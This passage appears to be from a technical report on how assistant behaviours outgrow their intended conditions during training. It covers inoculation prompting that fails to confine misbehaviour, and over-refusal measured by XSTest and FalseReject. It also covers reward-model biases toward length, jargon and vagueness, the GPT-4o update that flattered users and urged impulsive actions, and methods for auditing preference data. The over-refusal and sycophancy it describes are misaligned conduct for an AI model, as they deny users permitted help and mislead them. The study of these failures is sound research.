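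The boundary turned out to be leaky. The researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, in ordinary English and without the new token:

| System prompt | Harmful advice | Misbehaviour on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all four prompts had given 0% and 2%, so the words were not enough by themselves.

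In models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried the reverse, a prompt that contained the token but said the model was *not* in the special mode. Of the models from three training runs, one misbehaved on both sets of test questions, one still gave risky advice but did better on broader questions, and one improved on both, but none behaved well throughout. Their behaviour depended more on whether the token was present than on what the sentence meant. A policy with the same weakness might drop the paracetamol warning when a user writes "I'm not a pharmacist", because the message contains the word "pharmacist".

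A model can also learn irrelevant features as part of the condition. In some runs, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded risky advice together with obedience to formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. After training, adding formatting rules to a test question made these models misbehave more, even without the token. The rules had been in every training prompt, and nothing in training separated them from the real condition.

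Some of the harmful advice was in German, in capitals, in verse or in Shakespearean English. These styles appeared with and without the token, while the misbehaviour depended on it much more. The researchers wanted the styles to carry over, and their documents had tied only the misbehaviour to the token. For a personality like Nerdy, however, the style itself must appear only when the condition is met.

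The same method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter model. Ordinary inoculation prompting generally did as well or better.

A prompt can bring back a confined behaviour even when its wording differs from that of the training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier case in which "You write secure code" triggered the behaviour in a model inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They trained Qwen2.5 models with that prompt on several kinds of bad advice. The seven-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original prompt. Across many other prompts, the best predictor of misaligned answers was how closely the model's internal state just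 before it responded resembled its average state on the training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

When the confined behaviour was writing in capitals, similarity of meaning between prompts was not a useful predictor of where it appeared, with correlations of about −0.2, while internal similarity reached 0.90 or more. These correlations come from two sizes of one model family, and Kwon and colleagues did not alter the internal states to test whether the behaviour changed. Like the persona results, they suggest that the boundary depends on which prompts the model represents alike, which a developer can't tell from the wording.

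Other remedies also leave some misbehaviour in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and further training on harmless examples afterwards. All three often removed misbehaviour on standard tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original training, though less often than without the remedies.

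## Assistant behaviours that outgrow their conditions

OpenAI could trace its goblins because it knew which prompts the reward applied to. Most of the behaviours that users complain about have a murkier history. Four of the most familiar are all things that people sometimes want:

| Behaviour | When people want it | What over-generalisation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The answer would help someone do serious harm | Refusing to explain how to stop a computer program because the question contains the word "kill" |
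| Warning and hedging | The reader may not know about a real risk, or the answer is uncertain | Telling a ward pharmacist to consult a pharmacist |
| Long, structured answers | The question has many parts, or the reader wants depth | Headings and bullet points in reply to a yes-or-no question |
| Agreement and praise | The user is right, or the work is good | Congratulating a user on a plan that will lose them money |

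### Telling a lost condition from other causes

An assistant may overdo one of these behaviours for reasons other than a lost condition. The labellers may have liked the behaviour everywhere, so training reproduced their preference. The policy may have learned to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Or the developer may have chosen the behaviour, for example by accepting some needless refusals in order to stop dangerous answers.

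Matched pairs of prompts, one where the condition holds and one where it doesn't, help separate these causes. If labellers wanted the behaviour everywhere, people who judge both versions will prefer it in both. If the model has lost a condition, people's preference changes between the versions while the model's behaviour stays much the same. If a policy has exploited its reward model, people will often object to the answers even where the condition holds. A developer's choice usually appears outside the model's weights, in a written policy, a system prompt or a separate filter, and the behaviour changes when the developer changes those.

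Retraining can give stronger evidence. If developers add examples that make the condition clear, and the behaviour then disappears only where it doesn't belong, a missing condition was probably at least part of the cause. The causes can also combine, because a policy can easily exploit a reward model that lacks the condition by adding a warning to every response.

### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of over-refusal, and it uses nearly matched pairs of questions. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use figures of speech, harmless targets, or settings such as video games. The researchers then made small edits to produce 200 questions that a model should refuse. For example, a question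 about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) became one about killing a person. Three of the researchers classified the models' answers by hand.

| Model tested in 2023 | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
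| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's outright refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%, so an instruction the developer had written caused much of the problem. For the rest, Röttger and colleagues suspect "lexical overfitting". Words like "killing" may have appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, which would have taught the model to refuse requests containing them. The researchers could not check this because the training data were not public. A reward model takes the same kind of shortcut when 90% of its comparisons come from lay users.

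With its original prompt, Llama 2 refused outright to answer 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings. Its answers mostly acknowledged the setting that made the question safe, so it was not simply missing the context. When the researchers asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues point out that a developer might want this, because it is easy to disguise a dangerous request as one for a game or a novel. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert also blames the refusals of that period on cautious developers rather than on the training method, and notes that the complaint soon faded.

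XSTest, an over-refusal test set, is now too easy to distinguish between leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six production models on prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026. The models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts in the classic over-refusal sets.

FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, designed to be harder. To build it, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had a language model extract people, objects and ideas from toxic prompts and link them in a graph. A second model used the graph to write a prompt that looked dangerous but wasn't, and a third judged whether it was safe. The prompt was kept only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final model confirmed that it was harmless. Otherwise the second model tried again, using the feedback. Human annotators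 then selected about 1,100 test prompts across 44 categories. In the researchers' comparison of datasets, the same group of models refused an average of 40.5% of FalseReject's prompts and 12.1% of XSTest's. The researchers also tested 29 models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, with 87.5% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. Model size made no consistent difference. A Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 78.4%, and one with 405 billion complied with 56.3%.

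Because every prompt had to make some model fail, these rates are weak evidence of how often users meet a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3–4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real conversations, and some of those prompts may have warranted a refusal. FalseReject also measures a somewhat different failure from refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, where the prompt itself shows that the request is harmless. Its annotators kept prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context, which suggests that the prompt alone doesn't always show whether answering is safe. A model that refuses one of them may be guessing about context that the prompt leaves out.

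Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 across models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless borderline ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Training would produce this pattern if it mostly changed how readily a model refuses, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the pattern would also appear if developers chose different points on the same trade-off between the two kinds of error.

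Harmful compliance is harder to measure than needless refusal. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on needless refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356).

Some refusals come from filters outside the model, and Jordan logged these refusals separately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on its cybersecurity filters than for Opus 5, knowing that they would trigger more often. Developers choose these filter settings, and better preference data would not change them.

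Retraining also provides evidence about refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on general instructions, with and without FalseReject's training examples as about 10% of the mix. With the examples, Llama 3 8B gave useful answers to 98.8% of the harmless FalseReject prompts, compared with 57.4% without them. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless prompts, the rate rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. Results on four sets of harmful prompts stayed the same or improved slightly, so the drop in refusals was mainly on harmless prompts. Along with XSTest's pairs, this makes refusal the best-supported case of the four. But the researchers used supervised examples, so the experiment shows that training can supply the condition without showing that preference training had lost it.

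### Warnings and hedges

The same training set shows how correcting one behaviour can encourage another. FalseReject's answers are deliberately designed to explain the safe and unsafe readings of the question, answer the safe one, and close by urging caution. If part of the topic is risky, they also tell the user to clarify their intent or consult a qualified professional. A model that learns this format will stop refusing sensitive questions and start adding warnings to its answers, even when the ward pharmacist is asking. The 98.8% score doesn't measure whether those warnings were necessary, because it counts an answer with safety caveats as a success.

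XSTest includes a small measurement of needless warnings because it counts partial refusals. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 partly refused 68% of the questions that used figures of speech. It typically objected to the literal meaning and then answered the real question, for instance declining to promote anything harmful before listing ways to kill time at an airport. Automated scoring can miss partial refusals. GPT-4, as the judge, found them in 5.6% of Llama 2's answers to safe questions, while human annotators found them in 21.6%.

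People differ in how much hedging they like. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Its statistical model separates the effects of accuracy, length, formatting and tone, and allows tastes to vary between users. The average user mildly disliked tentative hedging, but the estimated spread of tastes implies that about 37% like it. The study does not record whether a particular hedge was justified.

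None of these measurements compares readers who need a warning with readers who don't. It is therefore plausible, but largely untested, that preference-based training teaches models to give warnings even when readers don't need them.

### Long and structured answers

The Arena votes give much better evidence that people's taste for length is conditional. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one wins 60% of the time on an average prompt, and 66% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation higher on one of the study's three prompt scores. The researchers derived these scores from numerical representations of the prompts, by looking for patterns that predict the features of winning answers. The scores therefore don't correspond neatly to a condition a person would state, such as "if the question is complicated".

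The preference for longer answers fades more often than it reverses. Fradkin and colleagues assume that the effect is linear, so the longer answer's win rate should fall to about 53% when the score is one standard deviation below average, and to 50% when it is about 1.4 standard deviations below. In this respect, length is more like the emoji instruction than the paracetamol warning.

The value of formatting depends more on who is asking. A user with average tastes prefers an answer with a table to the same answer without one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. The value of a table varies far more between users than with the prompt scores, so a reward model given only the prompt would miss most of what determines whether a user wants one.

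Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much it helps to know a user's tastes by simulating a service that picks the best of ten models' answers. The service's choice beat the best single model's answer 54% of the time when it knew only the prompt, and 65% of the time when it also knew the user's tastes. The votes date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the apparent variation between users may come from individual users' tastes changing from one question to the next.

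Lambert explains long answers more simply, saying that average users prefer them because they seem more thorough and that developers train models to match the average labeller. The Arena data support the first part. A reward model that learned only the average preference for length would be right on most prompts, so developers might not notice the missing condition. Extra detail can also be a safety problem. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

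### Five exaggerated features

Reward models can favour length even when people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

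The researchers tested four reward models trained on a public preference collection called Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, the models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%, which the paper calls the miscalibration rate. The results for the reward models varied widely by feature:

| Feature | Reward models choosing the exaggerated version | People choosing it | Change in miscalibration after correction, in points (95% interval) |
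|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | A little less often than people | About 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

People chose the longer version only a third of the time here, although longer answers usually win on Arena. This is probably because GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so the extra words added little information, whereas longer answers on Arena often contain more. People seem to prefer longer answers only when the length adds something, but these reward models favour length even when it doesn't. This condition concerns the content of the response, so even a prompt-free reward could partly capture it.

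Choosing a feature at the right rate is also different from choosing it in the right places. If reward models picked the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, people picked it 20.9% of the time, and the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would disagree on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. The actual rate was above 50%, so there is no sign that the reward models favoured jargon on the questions where people wanted it. For structure, the miscalibration rate was only 12.6%, but unrelated choices would give about 19% because both people and models nearly always picked the structured version. The human verdicts are noisy, however. The paper's agreement score for jargon implies that all three people agreed on only about a third of the pairs, even after the researchers removed ties and full splits.

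The bias could plausibly come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer was structured, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Those choices may often have been right, if the questions called for a list or a technical answer. On the rewritten pairs, where only the feature being tested varied, its correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices.

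The proposed correction adds training comparisons in which the answer with the feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons where neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these per feature lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also reduced the average difference between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

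Nearly all of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although with only 100 pairs per feature, these increases could be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

The new comparisons teach the reward model that jargon makes an answer worse, whoever is asking. The researchers used prompts to label whether each question is technical and whether it calls for a list, but they selected comparisons based only on the answers. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons, which may include some where the answer with more of the feature was better. A correction designed to preserve the condition would deliberately include many such cases.

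The study makes a strong case that reward models overrate some of these features. But it never tests the same two answers on questions that call for different ones, so it can't show whether the models lost a condition or overrate the feature everywhere.

### Agreement and praise

The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version much more often than the reward models did, about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the assistant often had no factual error to correct.

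The best-known case in a deployed assistant is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and began rolling back on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

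The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can turn a slight preference like this into a large change in behaviour. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

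OpenAI's offline tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. After withdrawing it, the company committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

Thumbs-up ratings are a poor record of the condition that the assistant should agree only when the user is right, because a user who is wrong and enjoys the agreement presses the same button as one who is right. If that happened often, the raters themselves wanted agreement whether or not they were right, and the condition was present only in the primary reward, which the update weakened. Lambert interprets the case as over-optimisation and suspects that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to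 improve. OpenAI's account does not report separate agreement rates for users who were right and wrong, or results from a training run without the ratings, so it does not establish which explanation is correct.

Users also want different things. OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". One writer may want encouragement with a first draft while another wants blunt criticism.

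Reducing praise across the board can make a model too discouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training may have lowered the model's warmth in general instead of teaching it when praise is deserved, but the two overall rates aren't enough to confirm this. Testers would have to give the model good and bad versions of the same work and see whether its praise changes.

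## Checking the preference data and the reward model

Developers can check for a lost condition long before they have a finished assistant to test. If they check the comparisons and then the reward model, they also learn which of the two needs fixing.

### Counting comparisons on each side

Developers can start by looking for conditions in the labelling guidelines, where a sentence with "if", "unless" or "except" probably states one. Any system prompt or personality setting that changes what a good answer looks like probably states one too. Once developers have listed the conditions, a language model can tag each comparison by whether a condition holds, does not hold or is unstated, and people can check a sample of the tags.

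The totals can still mislead, because a comparison provides evidence about the warning only if exactly one of its two responses contains it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use the term "measurable preferences" for the features that differ between the responses in a dataset's pairs. With invented numbers, a count for 20,000 medical comparisons might look like this:

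| Who is asking | Comparisons | Only one response has the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lay user, stated | 3,500 | 900 |
| Clinician, stated | 400 | 100 |
| Not stated | 16,100 | 4,200 |

Only 100 of the 20,000 comparisons can show whether clinicians want the warning. If that number were close to zero, relabelling the same pairs would not help, and the developers would have to generate new responses with and without the warning. For the 4,200 comparisons in the last row, the developers have to decide what the assistant should do when it can't tell who is asking.

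These counts depend heavily on how developers sample responses. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and these differed mostly in content.

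Another useful check is to count how often the same two responses appear with opposite labels depending on whether the condition holds. These are the comparisons a reward model cannot fit from the responses alone.

### Looking for the condition in the labels

The next step is a logistic regression on the comparisons where only one response has the warning and the prompt makes clear who is asking:

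log-odds that the first response wins = a + b·z + k·c + h·z·c + m·ℓ

Here z is 1 if the first response has the warning and −1 if the second does, c is 1 for clinicians and 0 for lay users, and ℓ is the difference in length. The preference for the warning is b among lay users and b + h among clinicians. If the labels contain the condition, it will appear in the interaction coefficient, h.

The condition's own term, k, measures whether clinicians' comparisons favour whichever response came first. If the order was random, k should be about zero, even when clinicians and lay users want opposite things. This is because the condition is the same for both responses and cancels out when they are compared, just as a reward model's prompt-only term cancels out of the reward gap.

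Suppose that labellers chose the warning in 810 of the 900 lay comparisons and in 30 of the 100 clinician comparisons. If we ignore length, b is ln 9, or about 2.20. For clinicians, b + h is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so h is about −3.04. A regression without the interaction would estimate a single preference of 1.66 in favour of the warning and would not show that the preference is reversed for clinicians.

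An h near zero means the labels show the same preference on both sides. If h is negative but b + h is still positive, clinicians want the warning less often but still want it. If b + h is about zero, they have no preference, as with the user who only cares about emojis in emails to the boss. The preference reverses only if b + h is negative, which takes more data to establish. With 100 clinician comparisons, the 95% interval for b + h runs from about −1.27 to −0.42. With only 10 comparisons and the same 30% rate, it runs from −2.20 to 0.51, so the developers could not tell a reversal from indifference.

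Response length is the most likely cause of a wrong conclusion. W is longer than N, so clinicians may be rejecting W because it takes longer to read rather than because it contains a warning. Adding an ℓ·c term can separate the two explanations, but only if the data also include short responses with a warning and long ones without.

Wrong tags make the interaction look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the users tagged as clinicians were lay users, the group's measured rate of choosing the warning would rise from 30% to 42%, and h would shrink to about −2.52. An interaction that large would still be detectable, but the errors might hide a smaller one.

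### Behaviours that the guidelines leave out

The regression can only test behaviours that someone thought to list. Movva and colleagues find candidate behaviours automatically. They use a text-embedding model to convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe its input with a few active features, represents that difference with about four of 32 available features. A language model reads five pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". A logistic regression then measures how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

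On seven public datasets, these few features recovered an average of 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. In the part of Community Alignment where annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations were not used to find the features, so the match is decent evidence that many of the features correspond to people's reasons.

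The datasets conflict. In votes from LMArena, a refusal lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and the source of each comparison then becomes hidden context, like the two sets of instructions that Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately merged. Adding the source to the regression as another condition would reveal the conflict.

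Some of the features concern how assistants respond without being told who is asking. HH-RLHF's annotators favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. Training on these labels would do little to make a reward model score a response higher for asking whether the user is a clinician or for stating the condition in the answer.

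The method still has no interaction term. It builds its features from the responses alone and averages each effect over all prompts. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt in the embeddings, but this didn't improve label prediction, possibly because responses often repeat the prompt's important details. However, a condition that applies to a small share of comparisons would barely change overall accuracy, so this result doesn't rule out such conditions.

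Developers could search for unlisted conditions by testing each discovered feature for an interaction with each prompt tag. With 32 features and 50 tags, they would run 1,600 tests, and about 80 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. They would then need to confirm any condition they found on comparisons not used in the search.

Another approach tries to identify the reasons behind people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference data into written principles. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model why someone might choose each option and condense the answers into 10 or 15 named dimensions. They then find the direction in an embedding model that corresponds to each dimension. After every choice, a person sees what the system would infer from it and can correct the inference. For example, a clinician who picked N could say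 that they wanted less safety advice, not a plainer layout.

In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections made predictions of later choices more accurate. The technique is less ready for assistants, because its dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between language model responses, compared with roughly 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

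### Testing the reward model with matched pairs

A clear interaction in the labels gives the reward model something to learn. To find out whether it did, developers can score W and N under two prompts that differ only in who is asking. The way they count the results matters a great deal:

| Reward model | 900 lay and 100 clinician prompts | Balanced matched pairs | Both halves of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
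| Always favours W | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Applies the condition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model that always favours W scores very well on the unbalanced test and no better than chance on balanced pairs. Only the strictest count, which requires both halves of a pair to be right, distinguishes it from guessing. Guessing gets 25% of pairs right, but a model that always gives the same answer gets none, because the two halves have opposite answers. A score below 25% is therefore a sign of a fixed preference, as with the reward model from Dou and colleagues that got 19% of its scenario pairs right.

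If a report gives only the accuracy on balanced pairs, readers can still work out a range for the stricter figure, the share of pairs on which the model gets both halves right. At 70% accuracy, that share is between 40% and 70%.

The reward gaps contain more information than right and wrong. Subtracting the clinician's gap from the lay user's cancels any general liking for W:

| Gap for lay user (W minus N) | Gap for clinician | Difference | Interpretation |
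|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 4 | The model applies the condition |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | It responds to the condition, but too weakly |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | It ignores the condition |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | It has the condition backwards |

The models in the second and third rows both choose W every time, but they need different repairs. One has learned the right connection and may only need more clinician comparisons to outweigh its general preference for warnings, while the other hasn't learned the connection at all. The difference can also be used for conditions that don't reverse anything, such as the emoji instruction, where there is no "right" answer to count outside emails to the boss.

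When building pairs, developers should state the condition in several ways, since a model might recognise "I'm a ward pharmacist" but miss "I'm on nights on the renal unit". Adding "I'm not a pharmacist" shows whether the model reacts to the word alone, and "I'm a plumber" shows whether any mention of a job has the same effect. Neither response should address the reader as a clinician or a patient, because the model could then choose correctly by matching words. A score of 25% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way with 100 pairs, and about 4 points with 400.

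### A benchmark where every response is right once

*RMGAP* applies the same principle on a larger scale. It started with prompts from public test sets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four responses to each prompt, in styles that differed clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that response would be the best choice.

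One example is about the meaning of "armed robbery". A terse, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so an item contains four responses and 12 prompts. Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. The result was 1,097 items with 13,164 prompts.

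Each response is correct in exactly one of the four situations, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairwise choices and 25% on picking the best of four. It would also have perfect consistency, which the benchmark defines as ranking the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt. A model that ranked the responses at random would have the same accuracies but would be consistent only 0.2% of the time.

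The developers tested 24 reward models. Some were ordinary scoring models, some were policies trained with DPO and used as judges through their implied reward, and others were general language models prompted to judge. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
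| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each response alone | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each response alone | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best models score about 20 points higher than a prompt-free reward on pairwise choices and 24 points higher on best-of-four. They clearly use the stated preference, but they pick the wrong response about half the time.

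Qwen3-235B was no more accurate than the Skywork model, although it has roughly 30 times as many parameters, and its rankings changed much more often when the prompt was reworded. Several models that scored each response on a ten-point scale were less than 50% accurate, the worst at 30%, probably because a tie counts as an error.

DPO policies did poorly at judging responses. A reward model from the Tulu 3 family reached 62.68% on pairwise choices, while a DPO policy with the same base model reached 55.38%, only slightly better than ignoring the prompt. The policy may still write responses in the right style, because its implied reward measures only how far training moved it from its starting point.

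The scoring model RM-Mistral-7B got 50.01% and 25.15%, almost exactly the same as a prompt-free reward. But no model in the study had a consistency above 60.4%, so RM-Mistral-7B's rankings must have changed with the wording of the prompt without following the requested style.

The benchmark may be easier than real use. Many of its prompts nearly name the style they want, such as a "precise, objective definition", whereas a clinician who asks about paracetamol doesn't mention brevity. The model that wrote the prompts had also seen the responses, so a reward model could sometimes find the right response by matching its content to the prompt. But some of the errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark, and it is unclear how well people would score. *RMGAP* covers only English and style, and it does not test whether training policies with higher-scoring reward models produces better assistants.

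### When the benchmark hides the condition

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that depend on the individual. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a profile made up of the user's earlier questions and a short list of what the user wants from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and another that deliberately does not. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, people rated the responses that follow the list between 4.84 and 4.93 and the others between 1.44 and 1.49.

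In the main test, the reward models were not given the profile, so their accuracy does not measure how well they apply personal conditions. The best result for any reward model was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues left the profile out because ordinary reward models are not trained on such material, and adding the raw profile lowered accuracy.

These scores therefore show that a model can do surprisingly well without knowing the condition, because what individuals want overlaps with what most people want. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, rated 4.30 to 4.72 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.99 for the others. Even classifiers given only function words, or only features like sentence length and punctuation, were correct up to 65% of the time. Unlike the four responses in *RMGAP*, each preferred response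 here has only one prompt, under which it is preferred, so a reward that ignores the prompt can score above 50%.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of wishes, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. This is good evidence that the task is solvable, although both responses were written using the same list. Most of the difficulty seems to be inferring from past questions what a user wants. Adding raw profiles lowered accuracy, but training a separate model to predict the list from the profile recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the level without any profile.

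Ma and colleagues also used six reward models to test whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting policy. The rank correlation was 0.37 after reinforcement learning and 0.26 when the reward model only chose among 16 responses. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models they could be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy in all three subject areas produced the second-best policy.

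### Prompt swaps and masking

Writing matched pairs takes time, but developers can get a rougher answer from comparisons they already have. One option is to swap in a different prompt and see whether the reward gap between the two responses changes. Random replacements, like those in Mao and colleagues' test, usually change the topic, so they reveal little about whether the reward depends on who is asking. A prompt about the same drug from a different kind of user is a better replacement, if the dataset contains one.

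A masking test removes the text that states the condition and measures how much the reward model's accuracy falls. If a reward model had learned the condition perfectly and treated unidentified users as lay users, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90% on the 900/100 set and to 50% on a balanced set. A small drop on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the condition.

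If masking the sentence causes no drop, the model may still be using the condition, because other parts of the prompt may reveal it. For example, ward abbreviations can still identify the user as a clinician after "I'm a pharmacist" is deleted. A drop, in turn, may occur only because the shortened prompt is unlike the model's training data. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of similar length, such as "I have a question about medicines", reduces that risk. Even then, masking can show that the model uses the sentence, but not that it draws the right conclusion from it. Testing that requires matched pairs, so swaps and masking are best used to choose which conditions to test that way.

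Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal state. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train simple classifiers to read six qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, from the state that a reward model uses to compute its score. RM-Mistral-7B averaged 76.2% on the easier version of this test, where each quality has two levels, but did no better than chance on *RMGAP*. A developer could train a similar classifier to detect "the user is a clinician". Success would show that the state contains this information, but not that the information affects the choice between W and N.

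### Searching the reward model for unlisted biases

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to find out what a reward model rewards, using a regression much like the one for labels. GPT-4 Turbo tagged the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and the regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward. For one public reward model, harmlessness added 2.09 points. An earlier version of that model, which had not trained on HH-RLHF, subtracted 0.85 points for it.

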